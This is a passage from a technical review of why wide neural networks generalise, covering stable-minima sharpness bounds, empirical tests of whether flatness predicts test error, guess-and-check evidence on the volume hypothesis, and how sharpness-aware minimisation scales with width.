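The bound follows from an inequality like the one for the toy model's flattest fit. At a perfect fit, the sharpness is at least the squared length of the average output gradient. The output bias β contributes 1 to this squared length. Each hidden unit contributes A² from its incoming weights and bias, and B² from its outgoing weight. These satisfy A² + B² ≥ 2AB ≥ 2|vₖ|‖wₖ‖gₖ. Adding the contributions shows that the sharpness is at least 1 + 2W, so a sharpness of at most 2/η implies W ≤ 1/η − ½.

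The factor gₖ is large for folds in the middle of the data and tiny for folds near the edge. For a single input spread evenly between −1 and 1, it is about 0.14 at x = 0 and 0.00017 at x = 0.9. With η = 0.4, W can be at most 2, so the slope can change by at most about 14 at x = 0 but by more than 11,000 at x = 0.9.

### Does width enter the bound?

The number of hidden units does not appear in the bound. If we split one unit into ten copies and divide its outgoing weight among them, W stays the same. At a fixed learning rate, a network with a million units therefore has the same limit on W as one with a hundred. This can help explain why extra width does not cause overfitting, but not why it improves generalisation, since the narrow network has the same guarantee.

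In practice, the learning rate may change with width. Putting a multiplier m on the sum over hidden units changes the limit to W ≤ 1/(ηm), where W still measures the folds of the function itself and we ignore the output bias. With the scalings from the first section and a constant η₀, this gives:

| | Multiplier m | Learning rate η | Limit on W |
|---|---|---|---|
| SP, squared loss | 1 | η₀/N | N/η₀ |
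| NTP | 1/√N | η₀ | √N/η₀ |
| μP | 1/N | η₀N | 1/η₀ |

Increasing the width from 100 to 10,000 hidden units loosens the limit by a factor of 100 in SP and 10 in NTP, but leaves it unchanged in μP. The guarantee of smoothness therefore weakens with width under SP and NTP, the two scalings that make training lazy.

Extra width can't always make up for a lack of depth. Nacson and colleagues describe a function that networks with one hidden layer can't approximate well at stable minima, whatever their width, unless the learning rate shrinks towards zero. A network with two hidden layers can represent the same function at a stable minimum.

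### From smooth functions to test error

A limit on W is useful only if it leads to low error on new data, which it does for networks with a single input. Qiao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Stable Minima Cannot Overfit in Univariate ReLU Networks*, extended the bound to networks that do not fit their data perfectly, which matters when the labels contain noise. They proved that gradient descent can't converge to a perfect fit of noisy labels at any width unless the learning rate is of order 1/n² or smaller, where n is the number of training examples. With 10,000 examples instead of 100, the learning rate would have to be about 10,000 times smaller.

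Qiao and colleagues also proved that the gap between the training loss and the loss on new data vanishes as n grows, except near the edges of the data. If training brings the loss below the noise variance, the mean squared error of the learned function falls almost as fast as n^(−4/5), so a hundred times as much data reduces the error about 40-fold. The error of lazy networks provably falls more slowly on this problem. They did not prove that gradient descent reaches such a solution, although it did in their experiments.

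The guarantee is much weaker when inputs have many dimensions. Liang, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stable Minima of ReLU Neural Networks Suffer from the Curse of Dimensionality*, studied inputs spread evenly over a ball in d dimensions. Flatness still implies generalisation, but the gap between training and test error is only guaranteed to shrink as about n^(−1/(2d+2)), where n is the number of training examples. They also proved that the worst-case error can't shrink faster than n^(−2/(d+1)). At that rate, reducing the error tenfold takes 1,000 times as many examples for d = 5 and 10¹⁵ times as many for d = 29. Solutions with small weights, which weight decay favours, do not have this problem.

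The weakness comes from the edge of the data, where gₖ is small. In high dimensions, most of a ball's volume lies near its surface, and a hyperplane can cut off just a few examples in many directions. A hidden unit that is active only on those examples can have large weights without adding much curvature. Liang and colleagues (2025) call this neural shattering. In one experiment, gradient descent with a large learning rate produced a mean squared error of about 1.1, while a penalty on the squared weights reduced it to about 0.06.

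Real data usually have more structure than an evenly filled ball. Liang, Cloninger and colleagues (2026), in *Generalization Below the Edge of Stability*, argue that generalisation depends on how easily hyperplanes can cut the data into small, separate groups. If the inputs lie on a mixture of m-dimensional balls inside a larger space, the generalisation gap shrinks at least about as fast as n^(−1/(2m+4)), so the exponent depends on m instead of the dimension of the larger space.

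Inputs on the surface of a sphere are the other extreme, because a hyperplane can separate any single example from all the others. A network with at most n hidden units can then memorise any labels for n examples at a flat minimum. For 100 examples with labels of 1 or −1, the sharpness of this minimum is at most 1.03, so it is stable at any learning rate below about 1.9. The minimum is flat because each hidden unit responds to only one example, and averaging the loss over the examples divides that unit's curvature by n.

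Liang and colleagues (2026) trained networks on 50 inputs with noisy labels. When the inputs lay on a sphere, the network learned the noise, and its mean squared error against the true function was 1.02, close to the noise variance of 1. When the inputs lay on 20 lines, the error was 0.07. Networks also took far longer to overfit images of handwritten digits than random Gaussian inputs. The experiments varied the data, and the tests of the predicted rates all used a width of 1,000, so they do not show how width affects overfitting.

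### Equally flat minima can generalise well or badly

Wen, Li and Ma (2023), in *Sharpness Minimization Algorithms Do Not Only Minimize Sharpness To Achieve Better Generalization*, found a similar failure on a simple classification task. Every input is a list of d numbers, each 1 or −1, and the label is the product of the first two. They measured flatness by the trace of the Hessian.

For a ReLU network with one hidden layer and no biases, all the flattest perfect fits to the training data provably generalise. Their error is about d/n, up to logarithmic factors, where d is the input dimension and n is the number of training examples. This is no longer true when the hidden units have biases. One of the flattest fits then memorises the data, using a separate hidden unit for each training example and returning zero for every other input. Another fit is just as flat but uses only four hidden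 units and gives the right answer for every input.

The two fits are equally flat. For the squared loss without the factor of ½, the trace at a perfect fit is twice the average squared length of the output gradient. That squared length is at least 2‖x′‖|y|, where x′ is the input with an extra 1 appended for the bias. With 30 inputs, ‖x′‖ = √31, so the trace is at least 4√31, or about 22.3. Both fits reach this value because each training example activates exactly one hidden unit, whose incoming and outgoing weights are balanced.

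With 100 training examples, the memorising solution needs 100 hidden units, while the correct one needs four. Widening the network from four units to 100 therefore adds a minimum that fails on all new inputs yet is as flat as any other. It does not lower the smallest possible trace.

Wen and colleagues then trained networks on 100 examples with 30 inputs each, using SAM with one example per batch. They compared SAM with gradient descent and weight decay:

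- Without biases, both methods generalised perfectly.
- With biases, SAM found a flatter minimum but generalised much worse.
- With a simplified form of layer normalisation, SAM generalised almost perfectly, even though flattest minima that memorise the data exist for this network too.

In the last case, something other than flatness must have steered SAM to a good solution. These experiments compared architectures, not widths.

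### Does sharpness predict test error in practice?

A weaker form of the second premise is that flatter networks usually generalise better. Andriushchenko and colleagues tested this in 2023 using adaptive sharpness, a measure that Dinh and colleagues' rescaling trick does not affect. They calculated the rank correlation between sharpness and test error, which is 1 if the networks are in the same order on both and −1 if the orders are opposite.

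Across 56 vision transformers trained on ImageNet with different regularisation settings, the correlation between sharpness and test error was close to zero or negative. Their test errors ranged from 21.8% to 37.2%. Another comparison used 50 copies of the language model BERT, fine-tuned on the same data with different random seeds. Their error on one test of unusual sentences ranged from 45% to 95%, but its correlation with sharpness was at most 0.04.

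Among 72 versions of the image model CLIP fine-tuned on ImageNet, the flatter ones consistently did worse on altered kinds of images, such as sketches. Larger learning rates led to flatter minima, but they also changed more of the features CLIP had learned from its much larger original dataset. Sharpness therefore partly reflected the learning rate, which can help or hurt depending on the task.

Sharpness might predict test error better for smaller networks that fit their training data. To test this, Andriushchenko and colleagues trained 200 residual networks and 200 vision transformers on CIFAR-10 and kept those with a training error of at most 1%. Sharpness and test error were strongly correlated among residual networks with the same data augmentation, but only weakly correlated across all the residual networks (0.30 and −0.36). For the transformers, the correlation was as low as −0.68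 without correcting for the scale of the outputs.

A simple linear model shows why the best sharpness measure for predicting test error depends on the data. Let f(x) = Σᵢ uᵢvᵢxᵢ, so that the coefficient of input i is uᵢvᵢ. With a suitable adaptive scaling and uncorrelated inputs, average-case sharpness is the sum of the absolute coefficients, while worst-case sharpness is the largest of them. The sum is a better guide to test error if only a few inputs matter, and the largest absolute coefficient is better if many do.

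In *A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima*, Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Yannakoudakis (2025) found that regularisation often produces networks that perform better and have sharper minima. They trained 18-layer residual networks on CIFAR-10 from ten random starts, using the same starting weights and data order for every method. The table gives two sharpness measures meant to be unaffected by rescaling. For both, a higher value means a sharper minimum, even though one is called "relative flatness".

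| Training method | Test accuracy | Fisher–Rao norm | Relative flatness |
|---|---|---|---|
| No regularisation | 72.0% | 0.03 | 35 |
| SAM | 79.4% | 0.11 | 75 |
| Data augmentation | 88.6% | 3.9 | 2,903 |
| Data augmentation and SAM | 90.8% | 5.6 | 4,971 |

Part of this pattern may come from the cross-entropy loss, whose curvature falls when predictions are confident and correct. This may make the unregularised networks look flat, because they classified every training image correctly, while those trained with both augmentation and SAM got about 98% right.

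Sharper networks were not always more accurate, either. When Mason-Williams and colleagues varied the radius of SAM's perturbations, a radius of 0.25 gave 83.5% accuracy, while a radius of 0.5 gave sharper networks, as measured by the Fisher–Rao norm, but only 62.9% accuracy. At the smallest radius, the networks were slightly flatter and slightly more accurate than the unregularised ones.

They suggest that sharpness reflects the complexity of the learned function. In a smaller experiment, they trained networks to separate points on two concentric circles. Moving the circles closer together made the minima sharper, although every network classified all the test points correctly. They kept each architecture fixed, so they did not test whether widening a network has the same effect.

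### Sharpness together with complexity

The PAC-Bayes bound contains both flatness and distance from the prior, so sharpness may predict generalisation only in combination with a measure of complexity. Cheng and colleagues tested this in 2026, measuring complexity by the size of the weights and by the function norm. The function norm is the overall size of a classifier's outputs on a fixed set of examples, after subtracting each example's average output across the classes.

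One study compared pairs of trained networks and counted a measure as wrong when the network with the lower value had the larger gap between test and training loss. For 18-layer residual networks trained with SGD on CIFAR-10, the adaptive trace of the Hessian was wrong for 55% of pairs, slightly worse than guessing, and the function norm was wrong for 26%. When one network was lower on both measures, it had the larger gap in only 1.2% of those pairs.

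Some of this improvement comes from leaving out pairs where the two measures disagree, which are probably harder to rank. Combining measures also barely helped for a wide residual network without batch normalisation on CIFAR-100, where the best combination was wrong 28% of the time, compared with 29% for the best single measure.

Cheng and colleagues varied the learning rate, batch size, weight decay and momentum, but not the width of a given architecture. Their closest comparison pooled 152 networks from four architectures. In this pool, sharpness under large perturbations was wrong for 2.1% of pairs when combined with the function norm, and for 30% when combined with the size of the weights instead. The function norm is also more suitable for comparing widths, because it depends only on the outputs, while the size of the weights changes with the number of weights and the parameterisation.

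### What a comparison across widths would need

To test whether flatness explains the benefit of width, an experiment would have to keep several other things fixed:

- **Feature learning.** The value of α√N should be the same at every width, as it is in μP.
- **The optimiser.** The base learning rate η₀ and the batch size should match, since both affect where sharpness settles.
- **The fit to the training data.** Networks should have similar training losses and similar confidence, especially under cross-entropy.
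- **The measure of flatness.** It should not change just because a wider network has more weights or uses different units for them.

The experiment would also have to vary flatness separately from width, for example by training networks of each width with several SAM radii. If flatness explains the benefit, a wide network should generalise no better than a narrow one whose minimum is equally flat.

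Yang and colleagues' connectivity experiment came close to this comparison, because its wide networks had higher test accuracy than narrow ones with nearly the same Hessian eigenvalues. The amount of feature learning may have differed between widths, but a difference in those eigenvalues can't explain the accuracy gap.

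## Does the gain from width come from the architecture or from the optimiser?

If flatness doesn't explain why wide networks generalise better, two other explanations remain. Widening may increase the share of perfect fits to the training data that also work on new data, in which case almost any training method would benefit. Or that share may stay the same while gradient descent gets better at finding the good fits. Researchers have trained networks without gradients to separate the two explanations.

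### The volume hypothesis

Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2023) proposed in *Loss Landscapes are All You Need* that networks generalise well mostly because of their architecture. According to their volume hypothesis, among the weight settings that fit the training data, those that generalise well fill a much larger volume than those that generalise badly. SGD would then find good solutions simply because they take up more of the space.

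Flatter minima take up more volume. Near a minimum with Hessian eigenvalues λ₁, λ₂ and so on, the region where the loss stays below a given level has a volume proportional to 1/√(λ₁λ₂⋯). But this volume depends on all the eigenvalues, while sharpness is only the largest. The hypothesis also concerns the total volume of good fits, which may be spread over many minima.

Chiang and colleagues tested the idea with a method called guess and check, which redraws every weight at random between −1 and 1 until the network classifies all the training examples correctly. This procedure does not favour any fit over another, so the average test accuracy of the resulting networks reflects the architecture and the range of weights, not an optimiser.

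Guess and check works only on tiny datasets. If a random network's answers were coin flips, fitting 16 examples with two classes would take about 65,000 draws on average, and fitting 32 would take more than 4 billion. Chiang and colleagues therefore used between 2 and 32 training images from two classes of MNIST or CIFAR-10. Their network, a small convolutional classifier called LeNet, had more than 10,000 weights. They found weights for such a network that classified every training image correctly and all 10,000 test images wrongly, which shows that bad fits exist.

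Random networks did about as well on new images as SGD-trained networks with similar training loss. Wider random networks also did better than narrower ones. Chiang and colleagues concluded that widening a network increases the share of fits that generalise well.

### A better starting point for SGD

Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, repeated the comparison and reached a different conclusion. They used LeNet as well as a five-layer fully connected network and a small residual network, again on pairs of classes from MNIST and CIFAR-10. Training sets had up to 32 images for MNIST and 24 for CIFAR-10. They trained with SGD on the cross-entropy loss, without weight decay or data augmentation, and kept only networks with no training errors.

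Their first objection was that Chiang and colleagues had started SGD from weights drawn between −1 and 1, which are much larger than usual. In a layer with 120 inputs, the variance of these weights is 1/3, compared with 1/60 under the common Kaiming initialisation, which makes the variance inversely proportional to the number of inputs. Large weights produce large outputs, so the cross-entropy loss and its gradient become tiny as soon as the network classifies every training image correctly. SGD then almost stops, leaving the images close to the boundary between the classes.

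Peleg and Hein measured the effect by training 2,000 LeNets on eight images of the digit 0 and eight of the digit 7. With the large initial weights, average test accuracy was 83.6% for SGD and 82.8% for guess and check. With better initialisations, SGD reached 96.3%. Guess and check did not improve, because multiplying a ReLU layer's weights by a positive constant rescales the outputs without changing the predicted class.

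They also started SGD from networks found by guess and check, which already fitted the training images. SGD raised their average test accuracy from 82.5% to 95%. Networks that fit the training data perfectly and have high test accuracy therefore exist, but they take up only a small part of the volume that fits the data. SGD reaches them anyway, which contradicts the volume hypothesis for these small datasets.

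### Does the share of good fits grow with width?

Peleg and Hein then varied the width of LeNet from 269 parameters to the full 43,746 (for MNIST). Even the smallest network could fit any labels for the training sets they used. For each width and training set size, they collected 100 networks that fit the training set from each method, and repeated this with four different sets of images.

The accuracy of SGD improved with width on every architecture and dataset tested. The accuracy of guess and check stayed about the same, apart from a slight improvement among the narrowest LeNets on CIFAR-10. The probability that a random network fits the training data also hardly changed. Peleg and Hein conclude that the gain from width comes from SGD. The networks found by guess and check showed no sign of overfitting as the number of weights grew.

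The narrow networks had the capacity to generalise. When Peleg and Hein trained the narrowest one on 400 images instead of a few dozen, it fitted them all and did well on new images. Its weights therefore also fit any small subset of those images, but SGD does not find such weights when it trains on the subset alone.

These experiments don't show which property of SGD improves with width. The wider networks separated the training images from the class boundary by a larger margin, which fits their higher accuracy. But Peleg and Hein used Kaiming initialisation, a form of SP, at all widths and did not hold the amount of feature learning fixed. Some of SGD's improvement could therefore come from a change in training regime as width increased.

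### How the choice of loss reverses the conclusion

The two groups disagree about width partly because they normalise the loss differently. Some normalisation is necessary because the cross-entropy loss depends on the scale of the outputs as well as on the predicted classes. Chiang and colleagues divided the outputs by the product of the layers' Frobenius norms (each is the square root of the sum of the layer's squared weights). They then compared networks within narrow bands of the resulting loss.

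This divisor grows with width even if the function stays the same. For example, an N × N matrix of random weights with variance 1/N has a Frobenius norm of about √N, but it stretches any input by a factor of at most about 2. Increasing N from 100 to 10,000 raises the norm from about 10 to about 100 and leaves the maximum stretch unchanged. A wide network therefore needs an unusually large margin to reach the same low-loss band as a narrow one. Accuracy within a band can then rise with width because the networks in that band are more exceptional, even if the typical fit does not change.

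Peleg and Hein instead divided each network's outputs by its steepest slope at any training or test image, an estimate of how fast the outputs can change with the input. With this normalisation, the accuracy of random networks within a fixed band fell as width increased, so the same networks appear to get better or worse with width depending on the divisor. Peleg and Hein therefore based their conclusion on the average accuracy of all networks that fit the training data, which requires no normalisation.

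### Why random networks level off

A short calculation shows why width should eventually stop affecting guess and check. In the toy model with x = 1, the output is a sum of N independent random terms. In SP and NTP, by the central limit theorem, this sum is approximately Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1 when N is large. The probability that the output is within 0.1 of a target of 1 is then about 4.8%, whether the network has 100 hidden units or 10,000.

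Similarly, as the layers of a deep ReLU network widen, its outputs on any fixed set of inputs approach a fixed joint Gaussian distribution, up to an overall scale that does not affect the predicted class. This distribution determines how likely a network is to fit the training labels and how accurate the networks that fit them are on new inputs. Both should therefore level off as width grows, although the networks that Peleg and Hein used are too narrow for the limit to be exact.

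Under guess and check, greater width can also make generalisation worse. *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (2025) proves this for matrix factorisation, where the task is to fill in the missing entries of a matrix by writing it as a product of other matrices. For a 2 × 2 matrix of ones with one entry missing, a single hidden unit gives a product of rank one, so the three known entries force the fourth to be 1. With many hidden units and random weights, the four entries become almost independent, so fitting three of them barely constrains the fourth. Image classifiers are less vulnerable because similar images produce similar outputs even in a random network.

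### What the depth results add

Peleg and Hein also varied depth, by removing layers from a LeNet with a third of the usual width. Guess and check did worse in deeper networks, and SGD either did worse or stayed the same. Deeper networks were also less likely to fit the data by chance. Since both methods followed a similar trend, Peleg and Hein attribute the effect of depth to the architecture.

They do not claim that depth is harmful in general, and networks with many layers generalise well when they have enough data. Their deeper networks also had more parameters (on MNIST, 4,753 in the deepest and 198 in the shallowest), so the comparison does not isolate depth. Whether depth helps random networks also depends on the task. In matrix factorisation, *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* proves the opposite trend, with guess and check improving as depth increases. A product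 of many random matrices tends to be dominated by a single direction, which helps if the target has low rank.

### Larger training sets

With only a few training images, poor minima may take up most of the volume. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize* (2025) compares networks trained on all 60,000 MNIST images, on 10% of them and on 1%. All three networks sit at minima of the loss computed on the 1% subset, but training on that subset never reaches minima like those found with more data. The paper suggests this is because the poorer minima fill a much larger volume. More data eliminates many of those minima, so the volume hypothesis could hold for large datasets even if it fails for small ones.

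Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026), in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, tested this on ten-class problems with 30, 300 and 600 training images. Guess and check would never finish on datasets this large, so they estimated the number of good and bad fits with the Wang–Landau algorithm from statistical physics. It takes a random walk through weight space, and each visit to a combination of training and test accuracy adds a penalty that makes a return less likely. Once the walk visits all the combinations about equally often, the size of each one's penalty shows how many weight settings produce it. To make this feasible, they restricted every weight to 1 or −1.

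The advantage of gradient training over random fits mostly shrank as the dataset grew, but it did not disappear in any of the networks tested. In the basic MNIST network, full-batch gradient descent was ahead by 30 percentage points with 30 images and by 13.5 points with 600.

They also doubled one hidden layer from 64 to 128 units. The table gives the test accuracy, in percent, before and after the change. For random fits, it gives the most common test accuracy among weight settings that fit the training data.

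| Data and training images | Random fits | Full-batch gradient descent | SGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 30 | 28.5 → 30.9 | 58.7 → 59.5 | 55.9 → 58.0 |
| MNIST, 300 | 66.6 → 68.7 | 83.2 → 84.1 | 78.3 → 83.6 |
| MNIST, 600 | 75.0 → 77.1 | 88.5 → 89.0 | 81.7 → 87.3 |
| Fashion-MNIST, 30 | 31.7 → 33.4 | 58.8 → 61.2 | 56.3 → 59.0 |
| Fashion-MNIST, 300 | 62.1 → 62.0 | 76.5 → 77.5 | 69.4 → 76.9 |
| Fashion-MNIST, 600 | 67.3 → 68.1 | 76.4 → 79.6 | 75.7 → 79.8 |

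Random fits improved with width in five of the six cases, unlike those of Peleg and Hein. The average gain was about 1.5 points, the same as for full-batch gradient descent, so the architecture could account for all of gradient descent's gain here. SGD gained about 4.6 points, but part of that may reflect more reliable training, because its results for the narrower network had standard deviations of up to 8 points between runs. Pakman and colleagues attribute the disagreement with Peleg and Hein to the particular networks and datasets. The width was doubled only once, so the results can't show whether the gain for random fits continues or levels off, as the Gaussian limit suggests it should.

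Theory explains why random fits can generalise at all, but it doesn't predict that they improve with width. Madhow and Wang (2026), in *Deep lifts*, consider a ReLU network of width N and depth D, with weights drawn uniformly from all the settings in a bounded range that fit n training examples. They assume that a smaller network, of width w and depth d, could explain the data. The large network then errs on a fraction of new inputs that is at most about

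wdND/n,

up to constants and logarithmic factors.

The argument compares the volume of weights that copy the small network inside the large one with the volume that fit the training examples but generalise badly. A copy only requires controlling the weights coming into w units in each layer, about wND in total. Most of the roughly N²D weights can take almost any value, so the copies fill a relatively large volume. A network that errs on a fraction ε of inputs fits n random examples with a probability of only about e^(−εn), so with enough examples the copies fill more volume than the bad fits.

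The bound grows in proportion to the width N, while the number of weights grows as N². Extra width therefore weakens the guarantee, but by less than the number of weights would suggest. If a fixed fraction of the labels is wrong, the bound for suitably deep networks levels off at about that fraction times N, so large widths are a greater problem when the labels are noisy.

### How sharpness-aware minimisation works

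If the optimiser matters, one that deliberately looks for flat minima may gain more from width than SGD does. With a radius of ρ, the aim of sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) is to

minimise over θ the largest value of L(θ + ε) with ‖ε‖ ≤ ρ.

Finding the exact maximum would take too long, so SAM approximates it in two steps:

1. Move uphill by a distance ρ along the gradient: ε = ρ∇L(θ)/‖∇L(θ)‖.
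2. Compute the gradient there and apply it to the original weights: θ ← θ − η∇L(θ + ε).

Each update of sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) needs two gradients, so it takes about twice as much computation as a step of SGD. For a small perturbation radius ρ, the second gradient is close to ∇L + ρH∇L/‖∇L‖. The extra term contains the Hessian H, so it changes the update most along directions of high curvature.

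A simplified version of SAM, which doesn't divide by the length of the gradient, has a stricter stability limit than gradient descent. On a parabola with curvature λ, it multiplies the weight's distance from the bottom by 1 − ηλ(1 + ρλ) at each step. A minimum is therefore stable only if

λ(1 + ρλ) ≤ 2/η.

For η = 0.1, gradient descent can settle at a sharpness of up to 20, while this version of SAM with ρ = 0.05 can settle only at up to about 12.4. *Critical Influence of Overparameterization on Sharpness-aware Minimization* (Shin, Lee and colleagues, 2023) derives the same condition for training with random batches, along with limits on how much the curvature can vary between examples.

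### SAM gains more in larger networks

Shin and colleagues compared SAM with SGD or Adam on eight tasks, using up to ten model sizes for each. The tasks were a synthetic regression problem, image classification on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, labelling parts of speech, judging the sentiment of film reviews, predicting properties of molecules and playing the video game Breakout. The models included a transformer and fully connected, convolutional, recurrent and graph networks.

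SAM's advantage tended to grow with the number of parameters on all eight tasks. In the smallest models, SAM was hardly better than the standard optimiser. This increase was largest with wrong labels. At the highest noise level, SAM's accuracy advantage rose from 5 to nearly 50 percentage points as the model grew. Large models with most of their weights removed gained an average of about 0.8 points from SAM, compared with 0.4 for small dense models with the same number of weights.

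Shin and colleagues explain the trend in two parts. First, a larger model has more possible solutions, including simpler and flatter ones. They trained ReLU networks with one hidden layer of 5, 10, 100 or 1,000 units to fit a curve. SAM and SGD found similar functions with up to 10 units, but with 100 or more, SAM's functions were much simpler than SGD's and varied less between random starts.

The toy model suggests that this part of the explanation depends on the parameterization. In SP and NTP, the minimum that training reaches gets sharper relative to the flattest one as the network widens. In μP it stays about 1.4 times as sharp, so widening the network gives SAM no more room to reduce sharpness. Repeating the experiments in μP would show whether SAM's growing advantage depends on width giving it more room.

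The second part is that SAM's preference for flat minima gets stronger in larger models. Shin and colleagues base this on the best value of ρ, which tended to increase with the number of parameters. All else equal, a larger ρ strengthens the preference. But they point out that a fixed ρ spread over more weights changes each one less, so ρ may have to grow just to keep the same effect. The increase in the best ρ is therefore weak evidence that the preference gets stronger.

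The units of the weights matter here too. When the toy model fits the data perfectly, the worst perturbation of length ρ raises the loss by about ½ρ² times the sharpness. To keep this rise the same at every width, ρ has to shrink as 1/√N in SP, stay constant in NTP and grow as √N in μP.

Shin and colleagues tested whether SAM's growing advantage could come from laziness, meaning that large networks behave like linear models. When they replaced the networks with their linear approximations, SAM did more than 10 points worse than SGD, so laziness does not explain the advantage.

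SAM's advantage did not grow reliably with model size when Shin and colleagues removed weight decay or early stopping. The same was true of vision transformers, which overfit more easily than convolutional networks, without pre-training on a large dataset. When the researchers increased depth instead of width, fully connected networks benefited more than residual ones.

### Why each layer needs its own radius

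*Sparsity-Adaptive Sharpness-Aware Minimization* (2026) notes that standard SAM uses one radius, ρ, for all the weights, so its effect depends on their scale. This is why SAM effectively perturbs only the last layer of a wide network, as *μP²* found. Haas, Xu and colleagues showed that even the best choice of ρ does not prevent this.

The version of μP without multipliers shows where the imbalance comes from. The output weights start at about 1/N in size, and the hidden activations are of order 1. Up to constant factors, the table gives the length of each layer's gradient, the length of its perturbation under standard SAM, and the perturbation length needed to change the layer's outputs by an amount that does not depend on width.

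| Layer | Gradient | Perturbation with one radius ρ | Perturbation needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | 1/√N | ρ/N | √N |
| Hidden | 1 | ρ/√N | 1 |
| Output | √N | ρ | 1/√N |

The output layer has by far the largest gradient, so it receives almost all of the perturbation, although it needs the least. Setting ρ to 1/√N gives the output layer the right amount. At a width of 10,000, each hidden layer then gets one ten-thousandth of what it needs, and the input layer gets even less. Raising ρ enough to perturb the hidden layers properly would change the network's output by an amount that grows with N.

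Haas, Xu and colleagues fix this by scaling the perturbation separately for each layer. The hidden layers need a factor of N more than the output layer, and the input layer needs a factor of N² more. These ratios match those of μP's learning rates (N for the input layer, 1 for the hidden layers and 1/N for the output layer) because SAM's perturbation is also a gradient step, but uphill. In the first section's form of μP, which uses multipliers, all the layers have gradients of similar length, so a single radius proportional to √N has the same effect.

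With this scaling, the best combination of learning rate and radius carried over from narrow to wide networks in experiments with fully connected networks, residual networks and vision transformers. Without it, widening a network can change which layers SAM regularises, as well as how much room SAM has to find flat minima. Comparisons of SAM's benefit across widths, such as Shin and colleagues', may therefore mix the two effects if they use a single radius for the whole network.
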